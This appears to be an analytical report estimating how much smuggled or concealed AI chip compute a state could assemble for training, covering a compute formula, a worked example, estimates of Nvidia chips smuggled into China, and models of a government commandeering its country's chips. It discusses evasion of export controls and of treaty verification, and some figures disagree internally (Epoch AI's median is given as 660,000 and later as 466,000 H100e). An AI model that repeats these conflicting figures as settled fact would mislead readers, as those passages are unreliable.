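# Estimating how much illicit AI compute a state could use for training

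## How a stock of chips becomes usable training compute

Illicit AI compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that someone has obtained in breach of export controls, or that a state conceals from the other parties to an agreement or uses against its terms. Analysts usually measure it in chips, but the number of chips is a poor guide to what a state could build. A chip helps to train an AI model only if the state can assign it to training, keep it running for months and link it to thousands of others. Usable training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips can contribute to training over a stated period, given these limits. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, a state with 100,000 top-end chips might be able to use about 8% of their theoretical output to train a model.

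### What AI chips do in training

The models behind chatbots are large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program feeds the model text in short fragments, called tokens, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that prediction more accurate. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An AI chip is a processor that does many of these calculations at once. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

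A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a training run's compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. For each token, training takes about two FLOP per parameter in the forward pass through the model and about four more in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens.

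*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, checked this shortcut against Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 16,384 of them running at 40% of that speed would need about 67 days to reach the shortcut's figure. This fits the two to four months that the study gives as the usual length of a large run.

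Regulators adopted total FLOP as a measure because models have tended to improve predictably as developers used more of it, and because developers can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Chips are also easier to control than data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that chips can be detected, withheld and counted, but lists diversion and evasion among the weaknesses of any policy that relies on this.

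FLOP is a looser measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, and Erben and colleagues think the link between compute and ability has weakened as developers have come to rely on later refinements and on longer reasoning when the model is in use. A FLOP total is better understood as the size of a training effort, since two states with the same total could end up with quite different models.

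### H100-equivalents and the number-format trap

Every country's stock contains more than one kind of chip, so analysts need a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, converts chips to H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

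A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to multiply, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. When it announced the H100, NVIDIA (2022) gave a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion for 8-bit numbers. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) tested the chip and found 8-bit arithmetic nearly twice as fast. Either figure is therefore a correct peak speed for an H100, depending on the number format.

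NVIDIA's current product page for the H100 also lists two misleading speeds: 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit. Both have an asterisk, which means "with sparsity" according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page. In this mode, half of the parameters are zero and the chip skips them. Without sparsity the speeds halve, to about 989 trillion for 16-bit and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit, so 1,979 can be either the 16-bit speed with sparsity or the 8-bit speed without it. Using 3,958 in place of 989 overstates the chip's 16-bit speed fourfold.

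In May 2025, Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* described 8-bit training as just emerging and said it might become standard by about 2028. Epoch AI now describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at the major laboratories, so the change seems to have come early there. The practical gain is smaller than chip specifications suggest. The largest speed-up over 16-bit training in NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* is about 1.6 times, among several 8-bit and 4-bit methods.

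The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speed also affects the conversion between chips. Epoch AI counts the Siyuan 590, a chip made by China's Cambricon, as 0.26 H100e based on its 8-bit speed. Its reported 16-bit speed is 345 trillion FLOP per second, by which it would count as 0.35 H100e. The roughly 110,000 units that Epoch AI thinks Cambricon sold in 2025 would total about 29,000 H100e by 8-bit speed or about 38,000 by 16-bit speed.

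Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, does 8-bit arithmetic only on whole numbers, which helps more with running a finished model than with training one. By rated speed, one H100 equals 3.2 A100s in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. But if the H100 trains in 8-bit and the A100s must stay in 16-bit, one H100 matches 6.4 A100s.

H100e is still a reasonable unit for training, but it measures only arithmetic and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Those omissions now matter a good deal for running models. Epoch AI estimates on its overview page *AI chips* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

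### Two senses of "illicit"

A chip can be illicit because of how it was imported, whatever it is used for. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and any such chips brought in without a licence are smuggled. The limits rest partly on total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, so the choice of number format mostly doesn't affect the result. The think tank IFP wrote in late 2025 that the H100 and its successor, the H200, exceeded the thresholds almost tenfold. The rules change, so a model that was once contraband can later be sold lawfully. Nvidia, for example, received a licence to sell H200s to China in late 2025.

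A chip can also be illicit because of what a state does with it. Suppose two governments agree to declare their AI chips and limit training runs. One of them could break the agreement by leaving some chips undeclared or by training a forbidden model on declared chips, even if it bought or manufactured every chip legally.

These two kinds of breach call for different estimates. With smuggling, the size of the stock is in dispute. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025 between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e. The next question is how much those chips add to what the country could train without them. Most of the holders are not the government, and it may or may not be able to make them pool their chips. Under a treaty, the other side may have a fair idea of the total from sales and production. The uncertainty is over how much a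 state could hide, for how long, and how much efficiency it would lose by hiding it.

Smuggled chips and hidden chips overlap, because a smuggled chip is already missing from the seller's records and is an obvious one to hide. An analyst who adds the two totals will count some chips twice.

### The formula

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) uses the standard calculation for a run that has already happened, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the average share of peak speed that the chips achieved. One of its examples is a small language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed 50% of that peak, the run used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

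A state that has not yet trained anything needs a longer version, because nobody knows how many chips it could bring to the project or in how many places they would stand:

usable training compute = stock × peak speed × diversion fraction × sustained utilisation × distributed-training efficiency × time

The stock is every AI chip that the state or its residents hold or can access, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). It includes chips they can access but don't own because a company may rent chips from someone else. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute that developers use from the compute they own for this reason. The size of the stock depends on trade and manufacturing, and outsiders estimate it mostly from company accounts and customs records. A chip's peak speed is a technical fact once the number format is chosen.

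The diversion fraction is the share of the stock that the state could assign to one training project. It is the most political of the factors because it depends on who owns the chips, what the law allows, and how much disruption a government would accept in the services that run on them. It also depends on the hardware, since some chips are too old or too poorly connected to be worth moving.

Sustained utilisation is the useful training work done over months, divided by what the assigned chips could do at peak speed. It is the product of three shares:

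- Occupancy is the share of time in which the chips have a job at all. It depends on organisation, and on how firmly the project can claim priority over other users.
- Uptime is the share of a job's time in which training moves forward, with no loss to faults or restarts.
- FLOP utilisation is the share of peak speed that reaches the model's calculations while training runs. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as typical.

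Uptime and FLOP utilisation are engineering matters, although a state that cannot hire the right engineers will do worse on both.

*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) describes how Google breaks down the efficiency of its own chips in nearly the same way. Google's counterpart to occupancy is a little stricter. It counts only the time when all of a job's chips are available together, because a large training job cannot start with only some of them. Its counterpart to uptime counts only progress saved in a checkpoint, a stored copy of the partly trained model, so the hours between the last checkpoint and a crash count as lost. Each step starts with the chip time left over from the previous one, so no loss is counted twice.

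Distributed-training efficiency is the compute that a single site would need for a given result, divided by the compute that several sites use to reach it. The loss has a technical cause, the slow links between distant sites, but the number of sites is often a political choice. A state may split a project across sites to hide it or because the chips are already in different cities. The length of a training run also depends mostly on politics, since a run can last until the owners want their chips back or, under a treaty, until someone finds it.

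When the number of chips changes during the project, one applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results, as the European Commission does for ordinary training runs. This will usually be necessary for a state that gathers chips gradually, because multiplying the final number of chips by the whole period would include work that some chips did for others before the project acquired them.

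### A worked example

A hypothetical state has 100,000 H100e, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (the H100's 16-bit figure, rounded). Its project lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

| Factor | Value | FLOP remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stock × peak speed × time | 100,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million | 8.6 × 10^26 |
| Diversion fraction | 0.3 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Occupancy | 0.9 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
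| Uptime | 0.95 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| FLOP utilisation | 0.4 | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| Distributed-training efficiency | 0.8 | 7.1 × 10^25 |

The state ends up with about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 8% of the undiscounted total. That is seven times the EU's threshold and a little less than the compute needed to train Llama 3.1 405B twice.

A company that owned all 100,000 H100e on one site and ran them as well as the state does would keep about 34% of the peak total, because it too loses compute to idle time, faults and waiting chips. The state would have only 24% of what the company keeps, because its compute is also reduced by the diversion fraction and the distributed-training efficiency (0.3 × 0.8). Comparisons between a state and a private laboratory should use this 24% rather than the state's one-twelfth share of peak, which includes losses that the company also has.

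The 7 × 10^25 FLOP also has to cover more than one final run. When the European Commission adds up a model's training compute, it leaves out exploratory research and tests of the finished model. A project needs both, so comparing its whole budget with the published totals of existing models overstates how large a model it could train.

### How errors combine

The European Commission allows developers a 30% margin of error when they report training compute, even though they have their own logs. An outsider's estimate of another state's capacity will be much less accurate. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for ordinary chip sales extend to about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and its range for smuggled chips extends more than a factor of two each way.

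The factors multiply, so their errors do too. Suppose the stock, the diversion fraction and the length of the project could each be half or double the central guess. If the three errors are independent, they will partly cancel, because all three guesses are unlikely to be too low at once. Independent errors add as squares on a logarithmic scale, so the combined factor is 2 raised to the power √3, or about 3.3. The answer in the invented example runs from roughly 2 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the errors are fully correlated, the factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the range is just under 10^25 to almost 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

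Treating the inputs as independent is convenient but often doubtful. A government that believes it is in a crisis would probably both seize more chips and hold them longer, so an estimate that is too low for one of these inputs is likely to be too low for the other. Other inputs move in opposite directions. As a state diverts a larger fraction of the country's chips, it has to use older and more scattered ones, which lowers its distributed-training efficiency. Estimators often use simulations to account for these relationships, as Epoch AI does for chip sales, drawing each input at random from its range thousands of times and reporting the spread of results. That spread is reliable only if the simulation's assumptions about which inputs move together are sound.

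Shares also cannot exceed 1. If distributed-training efficiency is estimated at 0.8, the true value could be half that, but at most 25% higher. The widest ranges account for most of the uncertainty in the result. If the stock and the diversion fraction are each uncertain by a factor of two, a 5% uncertainty in uptime makes practically no difference to the final range, and a week would be better spent studying the politics of diversion than refining the uptime estimate.

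### Double counting

When an estimate applies many discounts, it is easy to apply the same one twice, most often for idle chips. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 chips are unused. The analyst can remove them from the stock and treat the other 80,000 as fully occupied, or keep all 100,000 and set occupancy at 0.8. Doing both leaves 64,000 and understates the result by a fifth. There may be no reason to do either, because idle chips are the easiest for a state to take over, and the project could then put them to use. The formula should use the occupancy the project would achieve, which may be far higher than that of the present owners.

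Uninstalled chips can also be double-counted. Epoch AI counts chips that are ready for installation, including some that are not yet running in a data centre. An analyst who subtracts these chips from the stock and also lowers occupancy to account for them deducts the same loss twice. The same error occurs if the analyst leaves scattered chips out of the diversion fraction because they are hard to link, then applies a penalty for those links to the remaining chips. It also occurs if the analyst deducts for delays between sites when the FLOP utilisation figure comes from a run that already covered several buildings.

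FLOP utilisation is a share of a chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format, so an estimate of training compute has to use utilisation and peak speed for the same format. Suppose a run reaches 40% of the 16-bit peak, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic makes it 1.6 times faster. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so utilisation falls to 32%. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by the old 40% gives an estimate 25% too high, and multiplying the 16-bit peak by the new 32% gives half the true figure.

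## China's smuggled Nvidia chips

American law forbids the export of certain Nvidia chips to China, but China does not treat selling them as a crime, so vendors there advertise them online. Analysts have used evidence of the trade from both countries to estimate how many smuggled chips are in China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate, puts the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of about 660,000. The median is roughly a third of the compute inside China and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only chips that physically crossed the border, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

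### How Epoch AI counts undeclared chips

Smuggled chips are taken out of the legal supply chain and then sold to buyers in China. Epoch AI calls these two stages diversion and resale. It estimates the flow of chips separately at each stage and then combines the two estimates.

The diversion estimate starts from twelve cases in indictments and press investigations. Together, these cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90% of the compute. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

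This total could be too high, because some allegations may be false and some missing chips may have gone elsewhere. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the Supermicro servers that reached China, and zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed's contribution. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall. The total could also be too low, because most smuggling probably never comes to light. Epoch AI's middle guess is that investigators and journalists have detected 25% of it, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

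With middle values, the calculation adds three-quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100e (about 106,000), half of Megaspeed's 111,000 (about 55,000), and 30,000 from the other ten cases, for a total of 191,000. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for accuracy leaves 153,000, and dividing by 0.25 to account for detection gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation repeats this calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

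The estimate depends mostly on what share of the trade investigators caught. If the 153,000 H100e were 10% of the trade, the total would be about 1.5 million, and if they were 80%, it would be about 190,000. Epoch AI says it can't confidently choose between these rates from the evidence. But it argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

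The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found between 70 and 100 distributors in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips that year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,570 chips per seller, which gives about 118,000 chips. Some buyers import chips directly, so Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle 82% of the trade, which raises the estimate to about 144,000.

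For 2025, the resale estimate allows for much larger sellers between April and July. The United States also banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, in those months, and buyers turned to smugglers. The *Financial Times* reported that one seller moved almost $400 million of chips in that period. The resale estimate for both years combined is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

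Epoch AI then averages the random draws from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because indictments supply actual quantities for it. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the two sides are independent evidence. They partly overlap, since several dealers appear on both lists and some of the servers that the *Financial Times* saw on sale may have been the Supermicro ones. The real uncertainty is probably a little wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

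### Other counts of the same trade

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, gave the first prominent estimate of how many chips are smuggled to China. It estimates that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation models small orders through shell companies and large orders by cloud companies that act as fronts and re-export part of what they buy.

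The newsletter ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 140,000 and simulated 2025 separately. The supply-side half of its *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, estimates 452,000 smuggled H100e, with a range from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. News of the Supermicro case alone raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The three estimates are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be, because ChinaTalk used a number from CNAS and Epoch AI modelled its resale side on CNAS's method.

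Zakaria also counts 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 904,000 of Chinese-made chips and just over a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. With the smuggled chips, the total is about 2.8 million H100e, of which 1.8 million are inside China. Epoch AI's figures imply almost the same number inside China. The two estimates differ mainly in how much of that was smuggled, which is a quarter in Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk and a third in Epoch AI's.

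The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, starts from the work that China's AI companies do. Corvino estimates that serving users takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. Serving chips are busy about 55% of the time, so that implies 431,000 installed. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment. Dividing the total by that share also gives 2.8 million.

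This last step seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already allows for quiet hours on serving chips and for months when training chips have no run. The work in progress is the 237,000 for serving plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's total. The match between the two ChinaTalk figures is therefore weak support for either. The demand-side total also ranges from 1.9 million to 5.6 million across Corvino's own range for utilisation.

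In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 2.1 million chips if all were H200s, which draw 700 watts each, or 1.5 million if all were B200s, which draw 1,000 watts each. The B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, does about 2.5 times an H100's work, so the range is about 2.1 to 3.8 million H100e, well above the top of Epoch AI's range.

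SemiAnalysis did not disclose its chip count or what its 1.5-gigawatt figure includes. Servers also power other processors, fans and networking, so an eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If the figure covers whole servers, it amounts to about 1.2 million H100-class chips, which could fit within Epoch AI's range. The firm may also have counted shipments from 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, the US Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion, so the figure deserves some weight, but it is too vague to replace Epoch AI's estimate.

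| Estimate | What it counts | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | Smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Restricted Nvidia hardware in China | Over 1.5 gigawatts | Not given |
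| ChinaTalk, supply side | All Chinese compute, including rented | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | All Chinese compute, including rented | 2.8 million H100e | 1.9 to 5.6 million |

Official estimates have also risen. In July 2025, RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reported that US officials thought about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China. By October 2026, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, officials believed the number was above 115,000.

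Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on informants or prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to chips, the gap of roughly $3 billion would represent about 100,000 chips, or 170,000 H100e, through a single country. Some of these may be Megaspeed's, whose data centres are in Malaysia, so adding them all to the list of cases could count some chips twice.

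### What Nvidia concedes and what prosecutors allege

Nvidia long disputed that many of its chips were being diverted to China. In October 2026 a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion came to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and was "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic compute. The article, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, also quotes Nvidia as saying that tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries. If the percentage refers to those chips, and there are about 30 million of them, half a percent is 150,000 chips, close to the 157,000 in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

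Nvidia and Epoch AI may thus disagree very little about the known cases, but they disagree about the unknown ones and about what to compare them with. The smuggled share of Nvidia's worldwide fleet gives some indication of how well the company polices its sales. A comparison with China's other chips is more useful for estimating what China can train, and it makes the smuggled chips look more significant. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e is half its estimate for Chinese-made chips, and Epoch AI's 660,000 would be almost three-quarters of that same estimate.

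Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies. Huang had resigned in November over a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and the board had reinstated him 11 days later.

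Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, and had stopped selling to the company after it blocked some inspections. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The testimony matters for the estimates mainly because it settles that the trade exists, though it does little to establish how large the trade is.

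Court cases give better evidence of quantity, but the quantities they firmly document are small. The Supermicro indictment covers $2.5 billion in servers but explicitly describes only $510 million worth reaching China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the total did. At the case's average price, $510 million buys about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. In Taiwan, prosecutors accuse nine people of exporting 130 servers with B300 chips, a newer Blackwell model, and say that 74 reached China, or about 600 chips at the usual eight per server. Both cases are still before the courts. A plea deal in a third case, against the company Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s. In October 2026, US authorities arrested another man over servers with $300 million worth of chips.

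Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* attributes an estimate of about two million smuggled chips to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000, and two million is nearly twice the top of its range.

### Who has them

Nobody has published a breakdown of the smuggled stock by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* groups all mainland Chinese buyers of legal chips into one category and omits smuggled chips. Known holders of smuggled chips range from some of China's biggest companies to a college student with six chips.

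Large Chinese AI companies may hold many of the smuggled chips. Prosecutors allege that the $510 million of Supermicro servers went to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had used thousands of smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. The researcher Will DePue found traces of Blackwell training in the published parameters of models from DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot. DePue's method identifies the type of chip but not its location, and both companies could have used data centres abroad.

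The paper trail is best for server-rental firms, because they borrow against their machines and lenders register the collateral. Business Standard's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 million in AI servers in China* describes up to 764 servers and modules in such records. One rental firm, Century Litong, had pledged up to 512 of them in five deals, most of them at one data-centre complex in Shanghai. The records do not establish that these servers held banned chips.

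In a separate review of filings, Zhao, Wee and colleagues traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui (*Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*). Most had H100s or H200s and 28 had Blackwell chips, all of which are banned models. At eight chips per server, that is about 3,200 chips. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, another filing shows a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai, which its owner had pledged as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan.

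State bodies and universities also hold smuggled chips, usually very few. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. A security firm spotted 32 B300s in the network of the state-owned China Telecom. One of the larger orders on record, 2,400 H100s for $120 million, came from an electrical appliance maker.

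Order sizes vary just as widely. In 2024, a vendor in Shenzhen told reporters that companies asked for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another vendor described a single shipment of more than 2,000 (Deccan Herald, *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*). CNAS found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and those that gave quantities averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for loose cards. A project that wanted 100,000 chips would have to buy out more than 80 server lots of that size.

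These records probably make the stock look more scattered than it is. A company that pays cash files no collateral papers, and a large buyer doesn't need to use a marketplace. Two schemes account for most of the compute in the known cases, and sellers who move tens of thousands of chips presumably have some large customers. Still, companies that bought chips to run their own business must hold a good part of the stock, in batches of hundreds or a few thousand.

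### Old chips, new chips and no repairs

The stock also spans three chip generations. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and older A100s made up much of the rest. In 2025 the split between H100s or H200s and Blackwells was roughly even. Epoch's median estimate for that year is 280,000 chips, so about 140,000 would be Blackwells, worth some 350,000 H100e. Blackwells would be 30% of the chips in the whole stock but provide more than half of its compute.

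Chips of different generations are hard to combine in one training run. Usually each chip takes an equal share of every step, and the model's parameters cannot change until all the chips finish, so the fast chips wait for the slow ones. A cluster of 1,000 B200s and 1,000 H100s has a nominal capacity of 3,500 H100e, but with equal shares each B200 would work at an H100's pace and the cluster would deliver only 2,000. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, or keep the generations apart and use the older ones for experiments, which a project needs anyway. Either remedy takes effort, and a state in a hurry would probably build its main run around one generation and treat the others as extra capacity.

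Repairs are another difficulty. According to RCR Wireless, Nvidia told Bloomberg in 2025 that it offers no service or repairs for restricted products, and argued that building a data centre on smuggled chips was neither efficient nor cheap. ChinaTalk accepts that the lack of support makes it unclear how much of the smuggled compute would be usable in large clusters, but adds that engineers outside Nvidia may be able to fix the faults. This seems plausible, since Chinese companies have run large numbers of legal Nvidia chips for years. Some sellers also test the machines before handing them over.

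Without manufacturer support, failed chips aren't replaced, and ChinaTalk's count doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out. Faults also take longer to fix, which lowers uptime. This matters more in larger clusters, because one faulty server can halt a training run on thousands of chips. The same breakdown would matter little to a firm that rents out eight-chip servers. No source gives a failure rate for smuggled chips, so it is unknown how much these problems reduce the compute available for training.

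### Chips that already have work

CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1% to 40%, but only 6% of the inference capacity (used to run finished models for users), with a range from 1% to 30%. Both estimates count the same smuggled chips, but the shares differ because of the other chips China acquired, which were mostly Huawei's Ascend chips and H20s.

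An H20 has perhaps 15% of an H200's arithmetic speed, so it contributes little to training. But when a model generates an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to 224,000 H100e in arithmetic speed but nearly 1.8 million in memory speed.

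A government that wanted more training compute could move chatbots and other services onto H20s and Chinese chips, where they would run almost as well, and free the smuggled H100s and Blackwells for training. It may therefore be able to divert a larger share of smuggled chips to training than of China's chips in general.

Some of the best smuggled chips are already training models. According to ChinaTalk, China's training clusters depend on its strongest chips, including smuggled Blackwells. But it estimates that all training in the country uses only about 128,000 H100 equivalents, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Unless ChinaTalk's figure is far too low, most smuggled compute must be serving users, standing idle or waiting for installation. No source gives the proportions. Rental firms with loans to repay have strong reasons to keep their machines in paid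 use, while a state project could take uninstalled servers at almost no cost.

### How much one project could assemble

There appears to be no published estimate of the share of smuggled chips that a single project could bring together. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimate only the total stock, and ChinaTalk does not quantify its doubt about large clusters. The range that follows is therefore only a judgement.

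The low figure assumes a single company that uses only the chips it already has. If Alibaba received the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment, it would hold about 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate. It may also have other smuggled chips that nobody has reported, so 5% seems a reasonable low figure.

The middle estimate, 15% of the compute, is the product of three guesses. Perhaps 60% of the compute is in batches large enough to be worth moving, about half of that is of the generation the project chooses, and the owners could release half of those chips without dropping customers they cannot serve in other ways. The high estimate, about 40%, assumes the state would reach 80% of the compute, find a use for nearly every generation, and override most of the owners' other commitments. Whether a government would or legally could go that far is a separate question that involves far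 more than the smuggled chips.

Diverting 15% of the median estimated stock would give the state about 100,000 H100e. The plausible range is about 26,000 to 380,000 if the errors in the stock and the diversion fraction are independent, but they may not be. If Epoch AI has underestimated undetected smuggling, the extra chips probably came through large schemes with large customers, so a larger stock would also be easier to pool.

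For comparison, xAI trained Grok 3 on around 100,000 H100s. That was a leading effort in early 2025, but xAI aims to install 1.2 million Blackwell chips at its newer site, Colossus 2, equivalent to about 3 million H100s.

The middle guess already allows for small batches and mixed generations, so the later factors should leave them out.

| Factor | Smuggled Nvidia chips in China |
|---|---|
| Stock | 660,000 H100e through 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
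| Diversion fraction | Not estimated in the sources; reasoned range 5% to 40%, middle guess 15% |
| Sustained utilisation | Not estimated |
| Distributed-training efficiency | Not estimated |

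## Models of a state taking over its country's chips

The 15% guess for smuggled chips is based on the assumption that most owners keep their machines and their customers. A government that commandeered every AI chip in the country could divert a much larger share. Three published models of such a takeover use assumed diversion fractions between 90% and about 100%, which need checking against data on where the chips are and what work they already do.

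### Handing nine chips in ten to one lab

A 2026 model of military strikes on AI data centres includes the most explicit treatment of a takeover. It mainly estimates how much later the United States or China would reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, after losing a given share of its chips. The model projects each country's compute, subtracts the destroyed chips, and calculates when the country could reach the same level of training with what is left, allowing for progress in algorithms.

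The delay from destroying a country's chips shrinks quickly, because the stock grows so fast. Suppose a country's compute grows 2.25 times a year, the rate the model uses for the world, and an attack destroys 90% of it. A year later the country would have 1.35 times its original stock instead of 2.25 times, and would be about seven and a half months behind. After two years it would be less than three months behind. Attacks on chip factories cause a peak delay almost ten times as long as attacks on the largest data centres, though the effect fades once a country has installed most of the chips it needs. In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays a country by more than three years.

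The defending government can then respond by giving the leading lab nine-tenths of the surviving chips and of all chips installed later. The lab uses them only for its own research and development and stops serving customers, who previously used 37% of its compute.

Giving one lab most of the surviving chips almost cancels the effect on its development work of an attack on both the largest data centres and the chip factories. A lab that has 15% of its country's chips and spends 63% of them on development uses roughly 9.5% of the national stock for development. If an attack destroys 90% of the stock and the lab receives nine-tenths of the remainder, it has 9% of the original stock, all of it for development. The lab therefore has almost as much compute for development as before, and the loss falls on the chips' other users.

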